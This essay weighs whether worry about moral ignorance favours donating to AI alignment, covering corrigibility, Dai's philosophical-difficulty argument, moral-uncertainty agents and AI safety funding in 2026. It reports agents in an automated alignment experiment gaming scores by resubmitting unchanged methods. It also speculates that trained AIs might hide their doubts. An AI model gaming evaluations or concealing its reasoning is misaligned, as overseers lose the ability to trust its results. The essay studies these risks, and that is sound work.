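Preventing extinction ranks highest in the first column and lowest in the second. A donor who thinks the future will be good even with our present moral mistakes should lean towards preventing extinction, while one who thinks those mistakes could spoil it should lean towards reflection and reform. Differences in cost could reverse either conclusion, and costs are easier to estimate for work on vaccines than for work on constitutions.

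Funding one of these goods does not necessarily secure the others. A stockpile of protective equipment helps a society survive a pandemic whether it is free or a dictatorship. Universities and a free press can help people discover a wrong, but a permanent treaty may still prevent them from correcting it. A law that expires every ten years is little use if nobody is allowed to criticise it in between. Sometimes the goods conflict. Constant surveillance might stop someone from releasing an engineered virus, but it would also discourage people from voicing unpopular ideas, which is how moral corrections have usually started.

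MacAskill's *Better Futures* lists preventing autocracy and making major commitments explicitly temporary among the ways to keep options open. He would aim for viatopia, his term for an interim state from which society can steer itself towards a much better one, without deciding now what that better state should be. This aim suits a donor who worries that she is overlooking moral concerns better than survival alone does, but progress towards it is much harder to measure. For example, a government that promises to review a space treaty in twenty years may simply renew it, so the donor cannot tell from the promise whether her money has bought a real chance of correction.

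## Whether moral ignorance favours AI alignment over other causes

A donor who worries about permanent moral mistakes may think that AI alignment is the obvious place for her money. Her reasoning might run like this:

1. Present moral thinking is probably missing something serious.
2. Advanced AI will strongly affect whether people find the missing concern and act on it.
3. Alignment work makes it more likely that they will.
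4. An extra dollar spent on alignment raises the chance of correction by more than an extra dollar spent on other causes.
5. So donors should move money from other causes to alignment.

The record of past societies supports the first premise but is irrelevant to the third and fourth. Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't yet follow, because other causes do good without correcting moral mistakes, as malaria nets do by saving children's lives.

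### What the argument needs

The gain in correction has to outweigh whatever the donor gives up:

chance of a missed concern × value of correcting it × (alignment's effect on the chance of correction − the other cause's effect) > alignment's shortfall on known grounds

The shortfall is how much less good the alignment grant does than the other grant, judged by the facts and moral theories the donor already takes seriously.

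Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 0.6 chance that we are missing a moral concern, and that correcting the mistake would be worth 10,000 units of good. A grant to alignment raises the chance of correction by 0.3 percentage points, and the same grant to another cause raises it by 0.1. Alignment's expected advantage from correction is then 0.6 × 10,000 × 0.002 = 12 units. If alignment does 15 fewer units of good than the other cause, judged by the moral concerns we already recognise, the donor should keep funding the other cause. If she reads more history and raises her estimate that we are missing a concern from 0.6 to 0.9, alignment's advantage from correction becomes 18 units and she should switch.

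History can therefore change a close decision, but it can't do much more. Raising the probability from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the left side by half, and complete certainty would increase it by only two-thirds. The difference between the two causes' effects has no such limit, and it can be zero or negative.

| Alignment's effect minus the other cause's, in percentage points | Chance of a missed concern 0.6 | Chance of a missed concern 0.9 |
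|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 24 | 36 |
| +0.2 | 12 | 18 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | −6 | −9 |

In the bottom row, better evidence that society has missed something is a reason to give less to alignment. The donor may not know which row applies to her. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that the difference is +0.4 and a 40% chance it is −0.4, the expected difference is 0.08 points. At 0.6, that gives 4.8 units, less than a third of the shortfall.

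Some donors would fund alignment without this argument. The donor who averaged over her three theories put her whole budget into extinction risk, and she would be one of them if she thinks alignment work is the best way to reduce that risk. The argument matters most to someone who ranks alignment a close second, and its strength depends on which cause she ranks first. Preventing an engineered pandemic also keeps people alive to correct their mistakes, so the argument favours alignment over pandemic prevention only to the extent that alignment does more to make such correction possible.

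### How alignment could protect correction

Alignment can affect correction in two ways:

chance of correction = chance that people keep control of AI × chance that they correct the mistake if they do

The best case for alignment starts with the first factor. If an AI system with unrelated aims took control, human moral inquiry might end, or carry on among people who could no longer act on what they learned. The donor's other preparations would probably fail at the same time, because both her savings and any moral discoveries would be useless.

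Alignment could also raise the second factor, because a trustworthy AI could search for objections and check arguments far faster than philosophers can. This would require AI to become better at moral philosophy than current tests show it to be.

Suppose people have an 80% chance of keeping control. If they keep it, the earlier figures of 50% for finding the better view and 30% for acting on it give them a 15% chance of correcting the mistake, so the overall chance of correction is 12%. Alignment work that raises the chance of keeping control to 81% adds 0.15 percentage points to that total. If help from AI doubled the 15% to 30%, the same work would add 0.3 points, so keeping control matters more the better AI-assisted inquiry would go.

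This reasoning favours work on monitoring AI systems, limiting what they can do without permission, and making them corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them or switch them off. People can do this work without knowing which values are right. They can usually undo a misguided safety measure, but not extinction. For someone who expects to be wrong about ethics, a correctable AI is safer than one that acts on the best moral theory available.

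On these numbers, though, raising the second factor by one percentage point adds 0.8 points to the chance of correction, over five times as much as raising the first by one point. Alignment work that raises the first factor from 80% to 81% leaves the chance of correction about the same if it also lowers the second from 15% to about 14.8%.

### Obedient systems and mistaken people

The second factor could fall if AI faithfully did what mistaken people wanted. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) observe that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. They think the right alignment target depends on how much the system can affect. A personal assistant that can significantly affect only its user may follow that user's preferences, but a system that could shape humanity's whole future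 should not depend on one person's whims.

If slave traders in 1700 had owned obedient AI systems, they could have used them to track people who escaped and to predict revolts. Injustice has often been hard to enforce because officials refused orders or victims resisted, and obedient AI would make enforcement easier. But aligning a system with its user's intentions doesn't make those intentions permanent, because the system changes course if the user does. The danger comes from people who won't change their minds and can't be removed from power, or from systems trained to defend present values against revision. Moral ignorance therefore counts against building today's values firmly into powerful systems, and less clearly against teaching systems to follow instructions.

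In a comment on the forum post *Reminder*, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI and philosophy, says that alignment researchers wrongly imagine users like themselves, who are unsure about values and willing to think carefully about them. An AI could help such people by keeping them safe while they work out their own values. But many people have no interest in careful philosophy, and their values can shift a great deal through ordinary contact with others. Dai argues that giving such people enormous power could be as bad as a takeover by unaligned AI, because in both cases essentially random values would shape the universe.

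"Random" seems too strong. Most people love their families and dislike cruelty when they see it, so they start from a better place than an AI with arbitrary goals would. In the compass model, their angle of error is probably below 90 degrees. Dai's point is still a good objection to expecting alignment alone to produce moral progress. Another commenter doubts that there is a single moral truth but shares Dai's concern, arguing that some ways of reflecting are still plainly bad.

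Training an AI to be aligned might also make it a worse philosopher. Nobody has settled what values are, so a careful reasoner should be unsure whether there is an objective moral truth. If there is one, an AI might have reason to follow it rather than its users when the two conflict. A careful AI therefore could not be certain that serving people is right, and training that rewards complete loyalty would penalise the reasoning behind this doubt. The AI might settle on the view that there is no moral truth because that view conflicts least with its training. It might instead profess uncertainty without applying it to its own values, or learn to hide its doubts.

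This argument assumes that an AI's beliefs about ethics influence its behaviour. Uncertainty and deference may also be more compatible than the argument implies, because an AI that is unsure of its own values has a good reason to let people check it. Developers could also divide the work, so that one system studies philosophy without acting on it, another makes plans on behalf of people, and simpler tools only follow instructions. It is unclear whether the conflict would reappear in such an arrangement. A donor could at least fund tests of whether alignment training changes how a model reasons about ethics.

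### Dai's argument from philosophical difficulty

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai starts from the claim that a good long-term future requires right answers to many philosophical questions that people find very hard. Assuming that everything else about AI goes well, he lists five ways this part could go right:

1. People solve the important problems first and program the answers into AI.
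2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program AI to do it.
3. AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or uses simulated humans.
4. Everyone agrees to halt technological progress after AI arrives but before space settlement, and people spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy.
5. AI systems remain correctable by their users, and enough users care about philosophy for the future to turn out mostly good.

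Dai thinks something is likely to go wrong on every route, because people are easy to corrupt, companies compete and governments struggle to coordinate. One reader objected that a list of possible routes shows only what its author could imagine. Dai replied that it is useful evidence that a problem is hard when people have worked on it for some time and every plausible approach looks difficult.

The argument depends on how likely the routes are to fail together. If each of the five routes had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one works would be 67%. If there were also a 50% chance that competition or poor coordination blocks all five, the figure would fall to 34%. Dai's reasons seem to threaten several routes at once, but solving the problems in advance needs far less cooperation than halting technology.

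Another reader, drafting an opinion for a newsletter, was most hopeful about the fifth route. They thought that if alignment works and enough of the people overseeing AI care about philosophy, the problems may get solved in time. Dai answered that AI could corrupt those people's values first, either because someone uses it for that purpose or by accident. For example, a system that keeps asking its user difficult questions might change the user's values. The reader replied that an overseer could tell the AI to hold back risky questions until the two of them had worked out which ones do harm.

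They disagree mainly over whether AI will help philosophy as much as it helps technology. Dai expects the gap between the two to widen, since companies have more to gain from technical ability and the obvious ways of training AI to do philosophy look risky. The reader suspects the gap could narrow, because humans are good at technology but barely capable of philosophy, so AI may have more room to improve on them in philosophy. The reader called these intuitions fragile and probably wrong. Nobody has yet measured the two rates of progress side by side.

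If Dai is right, donors should fund research into how philosophical reasoning works and into how AI could distinguish a good argument from a merely persuasive one. His argument is also a reason to protect users from manipulation. It gives donors little reason to fund most commercial alignment work, which already has paying customers. The reader who disagreed with him still believed that almost nobody was working on the problem and that it deserved more thought.

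A milder objection is that a pretty good future might require only a few correct answers, even if the best one requires nearly all of them. Dai accepts there is a significant chance of this, but thinks anyone trying to reduce the risk of catastrophe should not count on it.

### Governance and slower development

The same dollar could instead fund AI governance work on laws and institutions. This work can directly raise the chance of correction under human control by keeping power dispersed, protecting critics and making early decisions about AI reversible. If a grant raised that chance from 15% to 15.2%, it would add 0.16 percentage points overall, slightly more than alignment work that raises the chance of keeping control by a full point. Nobody knows whether a typical governance grant has an effect close to this size.

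The two kinds of work also depend on each other, because a constitution won't restrain an AI system that nobody can control, and a controllable system is dangerous if one person controls it. *Reminder* favours giving many people a say in how AI is run, because that spreads the risk of any one group's moral errors. But Dai points out that if AI answers to its users, some will make reckless demands, and if it answers to the companies that build it, those companies acquire enormous and possibly corrupting power. Governance work is most useful where it finds arrangements between these extremes, such as subjecting the companies to outside checks without releasing dangerous systems to everyone.

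A third option is to slow AI development. Some people argue that nobody should build a powerful AI until moral philosophy can say which goals it ought to have. No government or company has ever met that standard, and philosophers may never agree. Dai himself thinks it fairly likely that solving the philosophical problems will take at least a hundred years, far longer than any delay a donor could realistically help bring about. A delay of a year or two would mainly help engineers keep control of AI or give governments time to prepare.

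Delaying AI could still be very valuable, and more so if people used the time to agree on how AI should handle moral disagreement, which they can do without resolving the disagreement. Delay also has drawbacks. If AI would have sped up the search for a cure, people would die waiting for it, and a delay that binds only the most careful developers might let less careful ones take the lead.

### Building moral uncertainty into AI

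Alignment might support moral correction more directly if AI systems allowed for several moral theories when they act. In an early attempt, Ecoffet and Lehman trained software agents on runaway-trolley problems in a small grid world. In one version, an agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, switch the trolley onto a track where it hits two people, or do nothing and let it hit a larger group. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the duty-based theory counts only harm the agent causes and treats pushing as worse than switching.

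The researchers first gave each theory an equal budget of votes, scaled by its credence. The agent then always chose the favourite option of the theory with more credence, and never the compromise of switching. When the researchers instead equalised the variance of the theories' scores, as MacAskill and colleagues recommend, the agent often chose switching. For example, suppose the larger group has ten people and each theory has credence 0.5. Pushing, switching and doing nothing score −1, −2 and −10 on the utilitarian theory and −4, −1 and 0 on the duty-based one. After normalisation, switching averages 0.49, doing nothing −0.21 and pushing −0.27, so the agent switches.

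Equalising variance again let an unwanted option change the outcome. When the researchers added a "doomsday" button to a simpler version of the problem, the agent did nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have switched the trolley, although pressing the button was never the best option under either theory.

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) lets the weight of each moral theory vary with the situation. In one example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many diabetics may need during a blockade. The robot begins with credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rule that it must help people in immediate danger. But it has too little time and computing power to predict how long the blockade will last, so its utilitarian estimate for the insulin is unreliable. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply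 the utilitarian weight for that option by 0.1 and rescale the weights to sum to 1, which leaves 0.13 for utilitarianism and 0.87 for the rule.

In their example, the insulin scores 1 on utilitarianism and 0 on the rule, and the patient scores 0 and 3. The robot therefore saves the patient, but it would have done so without the adjustment, because the original credences give the patient 1.2 and the insulin 0.6. The adjustment can also produce strange results. In a second example, two versions of utilitarianism rank the insulin above the patient, by 1 to 0 and by 4 to 3. Because the weights differ between the options, the insulin averages 2.2 and the patient 2.61, so the robot saves the patient even though both theories favour the insulin.

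Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. The comparison explains the arithmetic, but it doesn't make the choice better. The robot's problem is that it can't predict the blockade, which is ordinary factual uncertainty. It could lower its estimate of how many lives the insulin would save without changing its credence in utilitarianism.

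Dale and Saad worry about a different failure, in which a clever argument makes an AI drop its values. They focus on arguments that people have no good reason to trust their values, because evolution shaped those values and does not track moral truth. Such an argument might rightly undermine a prejudice against outsiders, but an AI that generalised from it might also stop caring about friendship. Dale and Saad would rather AI underreact than overreact to such arguments, because people can make a missed improvement later, while a sudden change of values in a powerful system could be catastrophic.

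One proposal is a parliament of AI systems with different training and moral outlooks, which acts only when most or all of its members agree. In a suggested test, three copies of GPT-4 take the roles of a utilitarian, a believer in duties and a defender of common sense. Researchers show them fabricated evidence against the belief that early death is bad, then ask them to vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget. The person is fictional, but the copies aren't told this. The parliament passes the test if at least one copy votes against the killing.

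If each of the parliament's three members has an independent 10% chance of falling for a bad argument, all three will fall for it 0.1% of the time. Three copies of one model probably share many weaknesses, so the protection could be much smaller. Requiring unanimity also blocks good arguments. If each member has an independent 50% chance of recognising a genuine moral discovery, the parliament will act on it 12.5% of the time. Dale and Saad accept mistakes of inaction because human overseers can update the members. But the overseers are no better placed than the AI to correct for a concern that nobody has thought of.

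All three designs work with moral views that somebody supplies. Ecoffet and Lehman's designers choose the theories and fix the credences, and Szabo and Modgil only change the weights. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that future agents might revise their own credences or derive new theories. That would be closer to what the donor wants but would make the agents' values harder to predict.

### How neglected alignment is in 2026

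The long neglect of AI risk doesn't make alignment short of money today. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate that total spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017. In 2026, staff at Coefficient Giving wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they expected to direct around $1 billion from Good Ventures, their main funding partner, to AI grants that year, plus additional money from dozens of other funders.

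The two figures don't cover quite the same work, but they suggest that budgets have grown about 110-fold. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar now solves less than a hundredth as much of the problem as it did in 2017. Alignment might still be the best use of money if the problem is large enough, or if people now know much better how to spend it, but a donor can't assume that the field is short of funds.

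Other funders are growing too. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20–40 million. Public funding is less steady. *The Alignment Project*, a coalition led by the British government's AI Security Institute, offered grants of up to £1 million but has closed to applications and is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

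The workforce has grown more slowly. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Of the 1,100, 600 worked on technical research. The true number is higher because the count missed some organisations. Coefficient Giving's expected AI grants alone come to about $900,000 for each person counted. Many of those people work at companies and don't need grants, and some grants pay for computing or for policy work outside the count. Even so, money seems to be arriving faster than people who can use it.

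Some work on missed moral concerns has very little funding. A gift of $1 million would more than double Rethink Priorities' budget for invertebrate projects but add only about 0.1% to a billion-dollar field. Dale and Saad say that the question of which values AI should have has received little attention compared with the technical problem. A donor persuaded by the argument from moral ignorance therefore has a better case for funding work on that question than for funding alignment as a whole.

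### Automated alignment research

AI systems have begun to do some technical alignment work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known faults in smaller models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, proposing a training method, testing it and sharing the result. They couldn't copy the behaviour of a stronger model or see the test questions.

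For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers then collected ideas on seven of the faults from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computers used for training, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960. The human researchers earned $150 an hour.

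The comparison overstates how well the agents did relative to people, because each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. The monitors also detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

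A second test was closer to how companies build new models. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 for about 60 hours. The resulting model had an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the same ten faults.

Cheap automated work could let a donor fund more research with the same money, because she wouldn't have to find people to hire. But companies can buy the same work, and they have commercial reasons to fix faults that annoy customers or embarrass the company. If a company would have fixed a fault anyway, the donor's grant to fix it adds little.

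The method also needs a benchmark, a test that gives a fault a numerical score. Chen and colleagues point out that when a fault is new or rare, the agents have no benchmark to improve against. One of the ten faults was social bias, which researchers can measure only because earlier generations fought to have discrimination recognised as wrong. Automated research can help make a model's behaviour reflect concerns that people already have, but nobody can write a benchmark for a concern they haven't thought of. Chen and colleagues suggest training a system to predict the faults of the next generation of models from those of earlier ones. That could reveal new faults, but people would still have to recognise them as faults.

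### Whether money is still the limit

Coefficient Giving's staff say that AI safety is short of grantmakers, people who can judge proposals and find projects worth funding. They made this claim in a job advert, so they had a reason to stress the shortage, but the growth in funding makes it plausible. A donor who can assess projects herself, or who becomes a grantmaker, may contribute more than one who gives to a large fund.

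Much more philanthropic money may be coming. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, and that people expect it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the main channels for new wealth from AI. Nan Ransohoff of Stripe estimates, according to TNW, that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away 10% of that each year would release about $37 billion.

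Only part of this money would go to AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital* projects $6.84 billion a year for AI safety, strictly defined. The projection relies on just two sources, the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. Both would become much easier to spend in 2028, but a fall in the value of AI companies could shrink both at once, and the founders' pledges are not legally binding.

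If the projection is right, it could reverse the result of the first example in this section, where a grant to alignment raised the chance of correction by 0.3 points and a grant to another cause raised it by 0.1. Suppose funding for alignment rises from $1 billion to $6.84 billion and returns are logarithmic. The same grant to alignment would then raise the chance by only about 0.04 points. Unless funding for the other cause grew nearly as fast, the donor's worry about missed concerns would be a reason to give to that cause instead.

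Money may remain scarce for work that the new funders are less likely to support. Some people in the field expect most of Anthropic's wealth to go to technical research, and say that research charities already have plenty of money while political advocacy is short of it. TNW points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. A donor whose wealth comes from elsewhere can fund critics of the companies, campaigns to slow development, or philosophers who question the values that the companies build into their systems. She can also save some money for a year when AI shares fall and other funders have to cut back.
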